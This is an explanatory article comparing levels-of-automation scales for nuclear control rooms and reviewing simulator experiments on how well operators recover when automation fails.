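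Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes the stages of a single decision, from suggestion to action. Endsley and Kaber's scale shows who does each part of the work, so an experimenter can change one part without changing the others. For example, levels 2 and 3 differ only in who implements the action, and levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in who selects it.

The numbers are not a strict ranking, however. At level 6 the person and the computer share the selection, but at level 7 the person makes it alone. Each of the four functions can be assigned in three ways, which allows 81 combinations, and the scale uses ten of them. The scale also has no separate function for diagnosis. Finding out why the tank is losing water has to count as part of monitoring or part of generating options, although it is often the hardest part of a reactor operator's job.

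### Recovery in a dynamic task

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels in an experiment with 30 university students. They published the full account in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), two years after describing the method and main results to the chemical engineers.

The students watched colored boxes of different sizes move toward the center of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the center. A partly eliminated box earned nothing. There were too many boxes to eliminate all of them, so the students needed a strategy for choosing which to process first. Depending on the level of automation, the computer could help with the strategy, the choice of boxes or the processing.

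The students worked in four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random, and the students had to control the task by hand for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions. If the trials were spread evenly, each of the ten levels had twelve trials and eighteen failures, which is not much data for comparing individual levels.

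Different levels did best on different measures:

| Measure | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes processed in normal operation | Action support, batch processing | Manual control, and levels where person and computer both generated options |
| Boxes missed | Rigid system, automated decision making | Manual control |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels where the person helped with implementation | Batch processing, automated decision making |
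| Comprehension | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared the selection | Manual control and the other levels |

Batch processing was among the best levels of automation while the computer worked but among the worst after it failed. The students could line up several boxes for the computer to process and then think about the next ones. Kaber and Endsley suggest that thinking ahead drew the students' attention away from the present, so they responded slowly when the computer stopped. A reactor operator might make the same mistake by starting an automatic sequence of valve movements and turning to the next page of the procedure before the sequence has finished.

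Endsley and Kaber conclude that, under normal conditions, people gain most from automating implementation, but that they recover less well from a failure if they have had no part in implementation. This complicates the case for intermediate levels of automation, because two of them, batch processing and automated decision making, led to poor recovery. Keeping the person involved in planning did not make up for removing them from implementation. The finding is also awkward for control room designers, because carrying out a chosen action is often the easiest part of a task to automate.

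### Why comprehension improved

The later experiment's results for situation awareness appear to contradict what Endsley and Kiris found in 1995. In both experiments, automation affected how well people understood the situation but largely didn't affect how well they perceived basic facts. Endsley and Kiris found that people understood less under full automation than under manual control, while the students in the later experiment understood more.

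Workload may explain the difference. The students had more boxes than they could handle, and Kaber and Endsley think that monitoring, planning and selecting left them too little time to take in the state of the task. When the computer did the selecting, they had time to notice which boxes mattered most and how much processing remained. Endsley and Kaber also found that workload was lower when the computer selected. People probably have enough time to understand a navigation problem without automation, so automating it removes a reason to think about it without freeing much time to do so.

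If this is right, the same automation could help a reactor crew in one situation and harm it in another. A computer that chooses the next action might improve the crew's understanding during an emergency, when they have many alarms and procedures to follow at once. On a quiet night shift, it might remove one of the few reasons to think about the plant. Neither experiment varied workload separately from the level of automation, so neither tested this explanation directly.

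Students using automated decision making understood the task relatively well but were among the slowest to regain control. This may be because the SAGAT questions were about the boxes, and a student could answer them correctly without noticing that the computer had stopped processing the boxes. A reactor operator likewise has to keep track of the automation as well as the plant.

### When two planners are worse than one

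Endsley and Kaber also found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. The computer's suggestions didn't take away any of the person's own options, but reading them and comparing them with one's own ideas took time while the boxes kept moving.

In 1993, Endsley and Kiris reviewed research on cockpit advice that supports the same conclusion. In one simulated flight task, pilots performed worse overall when they had to request advice from an expert system than when they had no advice, because requesting it took too much effort. When the advice appeared automatically, they performed better than with no advice. In another study, people decided more slowly when the system gave several options similar probabilities than when it gave no probabilities.

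Joint planning with the computer reduced the number of boxes the students processed. But automated decision making, in which the student and the computer both generate options, was one of the two levels with the fewest missed boxes. Students at that level might have handled fewer boxes but chosen them better. In a reactor, avoiding a missed task will often matter more than completing as many tasks as possible, so the result is a reason for caution about joint planning when time is short, but not a general argument against it.

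Kaber's doctoral research at Texas Tech University, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, added a second task. Thirty people processed targets while watching a gauge, using five of the ten levels of automation, and the automation ran for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 percent of the time. The level of automation mattered more for situation awareness and performance on the main task, while the share of time mattered more for workload and gauge monitoring. Batch processing again gave the best overall performance, but it was not the best level when the automation ran all the time, so a designer cannot choose the level first and the schedule afterward.

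### From colored boxes to a reactor

Kaber and Endsley expected intermediate levels of automation to make nuclear plants, refineries and foundries safer, and named controlling reactor coolant levels as one possible use. They had not tested any of this in a plant or a plant simulator. Endsley and Kaber had designed the scale for manufacturing, remote-controlled machines, air traffic control and piloting, where people have several goals and too many tasks for the time available. Reactor operators face those conditions in an emergency, but not during most of their working hours.

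The failures were also simpler than most failures in a reactor. When the automation stopped, the boxes were still on the screen, and the students had to notice the change and resume a task they already knew. A reactor operator who takes over a tank after its controller reaches its limit has to find a leak that the controller may have hidden for 40 minutes, and the automation may not come back after a minute.

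## How do the automation scales written for reactors divide control, and what did the revisions change?

Endsley and Kaber wrote their ten levels with several industries in mind. American reactor designers are more likely to meet a shorter scale in the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, usually known as NUREG-0700. NRC staff use these guidelines to review the displays, controls and automation in a proposed control room. Revision 3, from 2020, has five levels:

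| Level | What the automation does | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Nothing | Perform every task |
| 2. Shared operation | Performs some tasks | Perform the other tasks |
| 3. Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Watch closely, approve actions and intervene if they choose |
| 4. Operation by exception | Runs by itself unless it meets certain situations | Approve critical decisions and intervene if they choose |
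| 5. Autonomous operation | Runs entirely by itself, and operators normally cannot disable it | Monitor it, and back it up where this is necessary, feasible and permitted |

The NRC uses plant startup to show how operation by consent differs from operation by exception. Under consent, the automation performs one part of the startup and stops. The operator then checks the result and authorizes the next part. Under exception, the automation checks its own work and continues to the next part. It stops and notifies the operator only if something unexpected happens.

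An operator who may have to take over can use each stop under consent to catch up on the plant's condition while nothing is wrong, but can miss this chance by approving the next part without looking. The first stop under exception comes only after something has gone wrong.

The NRC's version of exception also differs from the one on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the computer announces an action and performs it unless a person vetoes it in time. If a valve sticks during startup and the operator doesn't respond, Sheridan and Verplank's computer carries out its next proposed action once the time to veto it has passed, while the NRC's kind of automation waits for the operator.

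Shared operation is a broad level. It covers plants where a computer diagnoses faults and operators move the valves, and plants where those roles are reversed.

Level 5, the top of the five-level scale, fits a reactor trip better than a plant that runs itself. Operators can start a trip by hand but normally cannot disable the system that triggers it. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, that system is automated but not autonomous, yet Level 5 would also include any future machine that plans and runs everything.

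The NRC gives specific advice on displays for three of the levels. In shared operation, operators need information to coordinate their tasks with the computer's. Under consent, they need to see what the automation has done, what remains, and whether conditions are right for it to continue. Under exception, they need to know why it stopped and what they can do next. This advice concerns the period after the automation stops, when an operator may already be behind. The general guidelines partly cover the earlier period, since they call for displays of the automation's goals, inputs and progress at any level.

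Revision 4 replaced this edition in January 2026. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) added a chapter on how displays and controls work together and made minor updates to five others, but they do not list the automation chapter among them.

### Six levels borrowed from driving

Alberti, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a different scale in *Automation levels for nuclear reactor operations* (2023). They borrowed part of its structure from the scale for self-driving cars published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Boring, Ulrich and Lew (2023), in *Levels of Digitization, Digitalization, and Automation for Advanced Reactors*, summarize the reactor levels and list the driving ones:

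| Level | Reactor scale | Driving scale | What the reactor's automation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | No automation | Nothing |
| 1 | Operator assistance | Driver assistance | Keeps a component in the state the operator chose |
| 2 | Automation by consent | Partial automation | Keeps a system in the condition the operator chose, under supervision |
| 3 | Automation by exception | Conditional automation | Performs tasks in limited conditions with the operator's approval, and the operator is the fallback |
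| 4 | High automation | High automation | Performs tasks in a wider range of conditions, with some fallback to the operator |
| 5 | Full automation | Full automation | Performs tasks in all conditions while an operator monitors remotely |

Driving researchers would call the tasks at Levels 3 to 5 operational and tactical. In a car, steering is operational, deciding to overtake is tactical, and choosing the destination is strategic. In a reactor, moving a valve would be operational and deciding to switch pumps would be tactical. Strategic decisions, such as when to shut down for refueling, stay with people even at Level 5.

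The new scale accounts for the conditions in which automation works. A car might drive itself only on highways in good weather, and a reactor's automation might run the plant only at steady power. A designer who claims Level 3 therefore has to specify the conditions in which it applies. The NRC's five levels have no equivalent requirement, although the NRC recognizes that a system may be at different levels at different times.

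The meaning of "consent" also changes. On the NRC's scale, the operator approves each batch of actions before it happens. In Boring and colleagues' summary of the new scale, the operator chooses the condition of a system and the automation maintains it. By that definition, an ordinary feedwater controller could count as automation by consent, even though it adjusts its valve all day without waiting for approval and could mask a leak while doing so. A designer who relied on the word alone might wrongly expect the automation to stop regularly for approval.

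### Who has to recover the plant?

The most important addition is fallback responsibility, the duty to bring the plant to a safe state when the automation cannot continue. A self-driving car at Level 3 can hand control to the person behind the wheel, but at Level 4 it has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. Choi and Kim (2026) report in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* that Alberti and colleagues also put a "tipping point" between Levels 3 and 4, where this responsibility passes from person to machine.

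Suppose a feedwater pump fails while the automation is holding a reactor at full power, and the automation cannot keep the steam generators supplied. At Level 3, an operator who may have done little for hours has to work out what happened and bring the plant to a safe state. At Level 5, it is much less dangerous for the operator to have lost track of the plant, provided that the automation can handle the failure.

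Level 4 is harder to interpret because Boring and colleagues summarize it as keeping "some operator fallback". If a designer cannot list in advance which failures the operator must handle, the operator has to stay ready for all of them, with even less practice than at Level 3. A designer could avoid this by naming those failures and training the crew for them.

Boring and colleagues draw their own line one level below the tipping point, between Levels 2 and 3. They call everything below it supported operation and everything above it automated operation, similar to the driving scale's division between features that support a driver and features that drive. The two lines are compatible, because the machine takes over the work at the lower line and the fallback at the tipping point. At Level 3, which lies between them, the machine does the work but a person has to take over when it fails, and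 this arrangement is the most likely to produce the out-of-the-loop problem.

New reactors may stay close to that arrangement for some time. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues do not expect fully autonomous control systems in nuclear plants soon, but they think AI will likely take on more responsibility, with a person still able to take control when necessary.

The comparison with cars has limits. A car parked at the roadside is usually safe, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Automation at Level 4 would have to stop the chain reaction, remove the remaining heat and confirm that the cooling was working, perhaps for days. A car also has one driver doing one job, whereas a reactor crew may have some systems at Level 1 and others at Level 3 during the same shift. A single level for the whole plant would not show how many of those systems the crew might have to take over at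 once.

The published reasons for the new scale have little to do with operators taking over. *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* (Agarwal, 2023) presents it as a response to the needs of new reactors, which are meant to be cheap to run, reliable, suited to remote or autonomous operation, and flexible enough for new markets. Its abstract does not mention the out-of-the-loop problem. Choi and Kim do discuss the problem, but they cite Endsley and Kiris for it rather than Alberti and colleagues. The tipping point marks when an operator must be able to take over, but it is not evidence that the operator will succeed.

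### Does the NRC's scale hold designers back?

Agarwal, who helped write the 2023 scale, argues that the principles behind the NRC's guidelines "implicitly limit" innovation in automation. The complaint mainly concerns reactors for remote places and customers without a power grid. *Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, a later set of slides (Agarwal, 2025), describes microreactors that are easy to install and have little or no staff on site.

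The complaint is hard to defend if taken literally. The five-level scale includes autonomous operation, so a designer can use it to describe a highly automated reactor. The NRC also states that the review criteria in its guidelines are not requirements and that reviewers may accept a design that departs from them.

But the guidelines assume that a capable operator is available. They generally expect people to be able to stop the automation and take over, and even at Level 5 operators back it up where they can. This suits a plant with a staffed control room, but the designer of a microreactor with nobody on site would have to provide remote control or argue for an exception to much of the chapter. The guidelines also offer no advice specific to Level 5.

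It is less clear that a new scale would solve this. Renaming a design "high automation" doesn't show that the machine can recover from its own failures, so a reviewer would still want evidence. Federal rules on minimum crew size may be a greater obstacle. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes in *Landscape of Automation in Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) that these rules limit how far a plant can reduce its staff.

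The NRC has begun to look for gaps in its guidance. Its staff worked on Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, which surveys highly automated designs to identify where reviewers may need new guidance. The survey does not assess whether the present guidance is adequate, but later reports may.

### A separate scale for procedures

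Choi and Kim report that Alberti and colleagues place computerized procedure systems at Level 1, operator assistance. This is a little odd because a system that displays instructions does not hold any component in a chosen state. The placement also groups very different products together, since one system might show a page of text while another might check the plant data, choose the next step and operate the valves.

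Choi and Kim, of the Korean university KAIST, therefore wrote a scale for procedure systems alone. They had small modular reactors in mind, where a few people may run several reactors from one room. The American company NuScale has NRC approval for three operators to control up to twelve reactors. Operators in such a plant would spend much of their time following procedures, possibly for more than one reactor at once.

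The scale has three dimensions, each with four possible values:

- **Information** can be absent, displayed as text, combined with live plant data, or used by the computer for diagnosis.
- **Decision support** can be absent, or consist of alerts, advice or recommendations.
- **Action** can be manual, by consent, by exception or autonomous.

The dimensions come from the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, with the first two combined. Choi and Kim say designers usually automate the gathering and the analysis of information together. From the 64 possible combinations they chose six:

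| Level | Information | Decision support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Digitized paper procedure | Text only | None | Manual |
| 2. Cognitive-aiding procedure | With live data | Alerts | Manual |
| 3. Decision-aiding procedure | With live data | Recommendations | Manual |
| 4. Procedure-based automation with consent | Diagnosis | Recommendations | By consent |
| 5. Procedure-based automation by exception | Diagnosis | Recommendations | By exception |
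| 6. Autonomous procedure execution | Diagnosis | Internal to the computer | Autonomous |

At Level 2, the screen marks the current step and shows the relevant readings next to it. At Level 3, the computer checks whether a procedure applies and recommends which branch to follow, but the operator still takes every action by hand. At Level 4, the operator presses a button such as "Execute" before each block of automatic actions. At Level 5, the computer announces an action and performs it unless the operator rejects it within a set time. At Level 6, the computer selects, starts, follows and ends procedures by itself, and the operator can only monitor and intervene.

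Choi and Kim also list 23 functions of a procedure system (they give the total as 22 in their text) and show the levels at which each is available. One function is sharing the state of a procedure between operators. It is unavailable at Level 1, and at Level 2 operators can see only how far their colleagues have got. From Level 3, operators share the full state in real time, which Choi and Kim consider close to essential when a small crew runs several reactors.

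Like Alberti and colleagues, Choi and Kim identify a tipping point between Levels 3 and 4, but theirs is where the computer first gets the authority to act and the operator becomes an approver. The operator keeps fallback responsibility at that point and still has to recover the plant if, for example, an approved sequence of valve movements goes wrong. Choi and Kim expect designs above this point to need more testing with people, because automated functions can add to the work of monitoring and taking over.

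Between the scale's Levels 3 and 4, the computer begins both to diagnose faults and to act. The scale therefore has no level for a computer that diagnoses the fault but leaves every action to the crew, although a cautious designer might well build one. If an experimenter found that operators recovered more slowly at Level 4 than at Level 3, they also couldn't tell from that result alone whether the automatic actions or the automatic diagnosis was the cause.

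Any scale that includes only a few combinations will have gaps like this. EPRI used Endsley and Kaber's ten levels to rate technologies in existing plants, including sensors that monitor lubricating oil. A computer collects and analyzes the sensor readings, and people decide how to respond to a problem and carry out the response. EPRI rated this as Level 2, action support, although at that level the computer also helps carry out the action, which the oil monitoring system does not do.

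### How new is the procedure scale?

A table in the procedures chapter of the NRC's guidelines is specific to nuclear plants, applies directly to procedure systems and analyzes the work stage by stage, although Choi and Kim conclude that no earlier scale combined these features. The table lists 15 functions under monitoring, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation, and a reviewer can rate each function as manual, advisory, shared or automated. The chapter draws on an NRC report from 2000 that Choi and Kim name as their largest source for procedure functions.

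The NRC's table is more precise in some ways. For example, a reviewer can record with it that a computer checks the logic of each step automatically, only advises on the next procedure, and leaves all control of equipment to the operator. On Choi and Kim's scale, the same system would be rated only as near Level 3.

Choi and Kim add the distinction between consent and exception. The NRC's table for procedures calls an action automated if the computer performs it without direct intervention, whether or not it notifies anyone. Choi and Kim's six levels are also easier to use at the start of a design, when engineers want to choose a type of product before they settle each function.

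Choi and Kim match their levels to the NRC's five and argue that their scale requires no change in established terms. Their argument holds for operation by consent but not for operation by exception, because their Level 5 has a veto window and the NRC's Level 4 does not require one. If a designer writes only "operation by exception" in a license application, a reviewer could reasonably expect the automation to stop when something unexpected happens, even though the designer meant it to go ahead.

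### Do Levels 1 to 3 keep operators in the loop?

Choi and Kim write that the levels at which operators keep all authority to act are meant to mitigate the out-of-the-loop problem. They cite only Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, which involved neither a reactor nor trained operators.

The experiment also does not support a boundary between Levels 3 and 4. Two of the intermediate levels that Endsley and Kiris tested, consensual AI and monitored AI, correspond to Choi and Kim's Levels 4 and 5. If the 1995 result applies to reactors, it is a reason to prefer Levels 3, 4 and 5 to Level 6, but it provides little evidence about whether operators should work the controls themselves.

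Levels 1 to 3 also differ greatly from one another. Level 1 displays a paper procedure on a screen, and it avoids the out-of-the-loop problem only because it adds no automation that an operator could lose track of. At Level 3, the computer determines whether the emergency procedure applies and which branch fits the readings. An operator can still process information passively while acting manually, following each recommendation and closing every valve by hand without working out why.

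Choi and Kim could find better support in Endsley and Kaber's later experiment. People who had helped with implementation recovered faster in it, although it did not involve reactor crews either.

Choi and Kim do cite a simulator study of computerized procedures, but it compares consent with exception, so it concerns Levels 4 and 5. They leave experiments with operators to future work, whereas Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested their own framework experimentally in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. A useful experiment would include the missing combination of automatic diagnosis and manual action. The experimenters could make the computer recommend the wrong branch at each level and measure how soon operators noticed, whether they understood the error and how long they took to correct it.

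Choi and Kim also suggest matching the level of automation to the type of procedure, with more in normal operation, where long monitoring wears down attention, and less in emergencies, where operators need to keep their authority and stay in the loop. If workload explains Endsley and Kaber's results, the advice should be almost the reverse, because automation would help operators' understanding most in a busy emergency and harm it most on a quiet shift.

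The recommendation for emergencies is easier to defend in reactors with passive cooling. SMART, a Korean small modular reactor design, can remove its decay heat for 72 hours without any action by operators, which gives the crew time to work slowly and by hand. Crews that have to act within minutes may need the computer's help, even if it somewhat reduces their understanding of the situation.

### When is a digital procedure automated?

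Boring and colleagues object to a common assumption in all this, that a plant moves along a single path from paper to screens to automation. They separate three kinds of change:

- **Digitization** puts existing information into digital form, as when a screen replaces a gauge and shows the same number.
- **Digitalization** adds functions that the old equipment lacked, such as a graph of how the number has changed.
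- **Automation** gives a machine some of the work of monitoring or control.

Digitalization and automation have separate scales, and a plant can move up one without moving up the other. A control room could be fully digital and still leave every decision to its operators. Boring and colleagues don't regard automation as inevitable or necessary for every part of a new reactor, and they think digitalization can help new plants sooner than automation can.

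Boring and colleagues apply the distinction between digitization and automation to a standard that sorts computerized procedures into three types. Type 1 shows the text, Type 2 adds live plant readings and Type 3 adds on-screen controls. A Type 3 procedure can still leave all the work to the operator, so the types are not levels of automation, though engineers might read them that way. Pressing a button on the procedure screen is no more automated than pressing one on a panel. Boring and colleagues therefore suggest a Type 4 for procedures that run steps automatically. By the same reasoning, the lowest level on Choi and Kim's scale is digitization without automation.

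The line between digitization and automation is not always clear. A Type 2 procedure can also compare the readings with the conditions in each step and show whether they are satisfied. Boring and colleagues count this as mainly digitization, although with a paper procedure the operator makes the comparison. The operator therefore loses a reason to think about the reading, even though the procedure moves no valves. This function resembles what Boring, Ulrich and Mortenson (2019) call information automation, in which a machine combines plant readings for the operator. In control automation, the machine acts on the plant.

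Boring and colleagues also offer a simple grid without numbered levels. It has four tasks (detecting, understanding, deciding and acting), which closely follow Parasuraman and colleagues' stages. A person, a machine or both can perform each task.

### One broken tube on four scales

In a steam generator, thousands of thin tubes separate the water in the primary cycle from the water in the secondary cycle. If a tube breaks, the higher pressure in the primary cycle pushes radioactive water into the secondary cycle, and steam could carry some of it out of the plant.

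The crew has to identify the damaged steam generator and isolate it by closing its valves. Then they cool the primary cycle with the undamaged generators and lower its pressure until water stops flowing through the break. They also have to stop the emergency pumps at the right time, because the pumps keep the pressure up and so keep water flowing through the break.

The table applies each scale's definitions to an invented control room with two steam generators, A and B. The tube has broken in B.

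| Step | NRC | Alberti and colleagues | Choi and Kim | Boring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor trips and the emergency pumps start automatically | 5, autonomous | Unclear: needs no approval, but works only in very limited conditions | Outside the scale | Acting: machine |
| The computer identifies B as damaged and recommends a procedure | 2, shared | 1, operator assistance | 3, decision-aiding | Understanding and deciding: shared |
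| An operator presses "Execute" and the computer isolates B | 3, consent | 2 by name, or 1 as part of a procedure system | 4, consent | Acting: shared |
| The computer announces each cooling step and takes it unless an operator objects within 30 seconds | 4 by name, but not an exact match | 3 by name, but not an exact match | 5, exception | Acting: machine |
| An operator stops the emergency pumps with on-screen controls | 1, manual | 0, no automation | 1, 2 or 3, depending on the guidance shown | Acting: shared |

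Some of the disagreement is only about numbering, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. On the NRC's scale, Level 3 means the automation needs approval before each action. On Choi and Kim's, it means nothing is done automatically, and on Alberti and colleagues', it means the machine runs part of the plant with the operator as its fallback.

The last row shows a substantive disagreement. Boring and colleagues' grid lists on-screen controls under shared action, but the NRC's definition makes the same action manual, since the operator decides when to stop the pumps and stops each one. The NRC's classification is more useful for predicting a takeover, because an operator who stops the pumps by touchscreen still has to judge the pressure and the leak, just as on an older panel. Boring and colleagues' own distinction between digitization and automation also supports the manual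 rating.

Choi and Kim's scale covers only the procedure system, so it leaves out the trip and the emergency pumps in the first row. The crew still has to check that both worked and later undo one of them. Rating only the procedure system would therefore understate how much automation the crew has to track.

How the cooling step runs depends heavily on which kind of exception the designer means. With a veto window, cooling continues even if the crew is too busy to respond. With the NRC's kind, an unexpected pressure reading would stop the process until someone dealt with it. If automation of the NRC's kind had been running the whole plant before the tube broke, the rupture itself could be the unexpected event that stopped it. The operators would then take over at the start of an accident, after a period when the automation had required no action from them.

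Suppose a radiation monitor fails and the computer names generator A instead of B. The ratings in the table stay the same, but an operator who presses "Execute" isolates the healthy generator while B continues to fill with radioactive water. To catch the mistake, someone has to notice that the level in B is rising faster than feedwater alone would raise it. The crew then has to isolate B, bring A back into use for cooling and decide which of the computer's other recommendations to distrust. On Alberti and colleagues' scale, the operators are clearly responsible for this recovery because the system is below Level 4. Only an experiment could measure how quickly they could do it after accepting the wrong diagnosis.

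## What have experiments on simulated reactors shown?

Testing the out-of-the-loop problem directly requires making the automation fail while a participant is supervising it, so that the participant has to take over. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory did this in 2015. In the minute after a fault, the process spent almost three times as long outside its limits when participants had been supervising full automation as when they had been controlling the process by hand. The process was an imaginary chemical plant, and the participants were not reactor operators. Later experiments for the NRC used realistic reactor panels, but the automation failed only by giving wrong answers, and no participant had to recover a plant that was out of control.

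### Idaho's chemical plant

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments, one from 2014 and one from 2015. The researchers built their own simulator because most advanced reactors were still early designs and trained operators were hard to find. Participants worked for a fictional company that heated water, stored it and mixed it with a chemical in two tanks, one for each customer. They had to keep four tank levels, one temperature and two concentrations within limits. The two mixing tanks correspond to a small modular reactor that supplies both electricity and heat, and the customers' changing orders to changing demand for power.

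The experiments compared four levels of automation:

- Under manual control, the participant set every valve, pump and heater.
- At the intermediate level, the computer proposed a correction when a quantity was about to leave its limits, and made the correction if the participant confirmed it. This is operation by consent, although participants could also make their own adjustments.
- At the adaptable level, the participant could hand sections of the plant to the computer and take them back. This is adaptive automation under the operator's command.
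- At the automatic level, the computer ran everything, and the participant could switch individual pumps and valves to manual.

In 2014, 101 psychology students at Idaho State University each spent about an hour on the experiment. The researchers expected adaptable automation to give the best combination of performance and situation awareness, but found no difference between it and the intermediate level. The automation did fail in this experiment, but the result is hard to interpret as a measure of how well people recover from such failures, because many students were already overwhelmed. The students had little training, manual control took many actions a minute, and many students lost control of the process and never regained it.

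The 2015 experiment dealt with these problems. Its 16 participants were laboratory employees aged 19 to 63, four of whom had worked in process control. Each took part for about ten hours over five days, and had to run the process by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before going on. The researchers also redesigned the screen and made the process easier to stabilize. If a participant lost control completely, the simulator recorded a shutdown and reset itself.

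Each participant then completed sixteen 20-minute scenarios, four at each level. A typical scenario contained two changes in a customer's order and two faults. In a fault, either the automation failed or a pump began to lose flow without any explicit warning. The participant had to correct the fault by setting the pump by hand, which meant taking over from the computer if it had been running the pump.

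### What automation gained and lost

The table shows how many seconds per minute the process spent outside its limits, and how often a fault led to a shutdown:

| Level | Minute before a change of order | Minute after the new order began | Minute after a fault | Shutdowns per 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 11 |
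| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 13 |

The performance ranking of the automation levels reverses after a fault. Under manual control, performance in the minute after a fault was no worse than in an ordinary minute. This comparison slightly favors manual control, because the simulator introduced faults only when every quantity was within its limits. Under full automation, time outside the limits rose from almost none in an ordinary minute to more than a quarter of the minute after a fault.

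Le Blanc and colleagues report these averages without significance tests, and participants' average time outside the limits after a fault ranged from 2 to 35 seconds. But every participant worked at every level of automation, so differences in ability cannot easily explain the pattern.

It is less clear why recovery took longer. A participant at the automatic level had to notice the fault, switch the pump to manual and choose a new setting. A participant at the manual level did not have to switch and had probably adjusted the pump recently. The extra seconds therefore include the time spent switching as well as any delay in noticing or understanding the fault. Time outside the limits covers the whole recovery, so it cannot show how much each of these contributed.

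Even counting faults, the process spent less time outside its limits under full automation than under manual control, unless the effects of a fault lasted well beyond the minute that the researchers measured. Full automation reduced the time outside the limits by 5.7 seconds in an ordinary minute and increased it by 10.9 seconds in the minute after a fault. Two ordinary minutes were therefore enough to offset one fault, and faults came only about every ten minutes.

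Minimizing total time outside the limits may be the wrong goal for a reactor, because one long deviation can trip the plant or damage equipment, while twenty brief ones may do no harm. Faults led to shutdowns about twice as often under full automation as under manual control. A designer has to weigh many small improvements from automation against a few worse failures, and the right choice depends on how rare and how serious those failures are.

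Adaptable automation did not avoid this trade-off. Performance in normal operation was close to that under full automation, but recovery was slower than at the intermediate level. Participants had probably automated most of the plant. They could automate the mixing tanks only if they had also automated the earlier tanks, so anyone who kept part of the plant in manual was controlling the mixing tanks by hand. The faults occurred in the pumps that supplied the chemical to those tanks, so if participants had kept the tanks in manual, recovery should have looked more like recovery under manual control.

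Results after faults were nearly the same at the intermediate level as under manual control, which supports Endsley and Kiris's case for keeping people involved in decisions. However, the gain in normal operation was modest and almost disappeared just after a change of order.

### Slower recovery with little loss of awareness

Le Blanc and colleagues also tested situation awareness by freezing the simulation three times in each scenario, as in SAGAT. For one question, participants had to identify which of the seven quantities were outside their limits. They scored 6.83 out of 7 on average under manual control and about 6.95 at the other three levels. Another question covered changes, malfunctions and shutdowns in the previous three minutes. Participants scored highest on it under manual control (5.81 out of 6) and lowest under full automation (5.73).

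These results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that full automation reduced awareness. Scores on the second question differed by less than a tenth of a point. Scores on the first question were higher under automation, but that question was also easier under automation because the right answer was usually "nothing is out of range." Nearly everyone scored close to the maximum on both questions, so the scores could show little difference between levels of automation.

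The clearest finding is that participants supervising automation could report the state of the process almost perfectly and still take much longer to bring it back under control. The questions did not test whether they understood how the pumps were set or what would happen next. An operator needs to understand both to take over, and Endsley and Kiris had already found that people can still know the facts but no longer understand what they mean.

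Participants rated workload lowest under automatic control and highest under manual control. They rated adaptable automation the most stable and least complex level, but recovered from faults more slowly with it than at the intermediate level. Operators' preferences therefore don't reliably predict which design will help them most when it fails.

The experiment may understate the problem in a real plant, because people monitor automation less well when it is reliable. The Idaho participants faced a fault about every ten minutes and knew another was coming. A reactor operator might supervise a controller for months without seeing it fail. But a licensed operator has much more training than the participants did, and a crew to help.

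### Approving or vetoing an emergency procedure

*Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) lists seven ways in which people and automation can fail together. The Idaho experiments tested one of these, in which the automation fails and the operator cannot recover the plant. The NRC's recent experiments are closer to another, in which the operator relies on the automation inappropriately, because participants had to decide whether to accept answers that were occasionally wrong.

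*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) compares operation by consent with operation by exception. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe the same experiment in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, written for the NRC, which runs the facility with the University of Central Florida. The 45 participants were students at the university, and none had operated a nuclear control system.

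The students worked at touchscreens that reproduced reactor control panels, and a separate screen showed a computerized procedure. The procedure came from the emergency instructions for a plant that has lost all its alternating-current power. It had 25 steps:

- In 17 checking steps, the student found a control or gauge and confirmed its state.
- In 4 detection steps, the student watched a gauge for a change.
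- In 4 response steps, the student found a control and opened or shut it.

The automation helped with every step. At the consent level, the student had to approve or override its answer. At the exception level, the answer stood unless the student overrode it within a set time. Watkins and colleagues take both names from the NRC's five-level scale, but their exception level is the veto window of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The results therefore may not apply to automation that stops and waits when something unexpected happens.

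Each student completed the procedure once at each level. As a second task, the student watched twelve gauges and tapped any that fell below 20 percent, which happened ten times in each scenario. Someone busy with the main task should have less attention to spare and react more slowly to the gauges.

### Faster responses but more time pressure

The measures of workload disagreed:

| Measure | Consent | Exception | Level with less apparent workload |
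|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a low gauge | 12.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds | Exception |
| Low gauges noticed | 59% | 65% | No clear difference |
| Self-rated time pressure, out of 100 | 19 | 28 | Consent |
| Self-rated overall workload, out of 100 | 22 | 25 | No clear difference |
| Increase in heart-rate variability from rest | 64% | 35% | Consent |

Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall with mental effort, so the smaller increase under exception suggests more effort. The students also rated their workload higher under exception during the procedure, and one measure of brain activity also indicated a higher workload. But movement and speech affect heart and brain signals too, and the students had to reach for controls.

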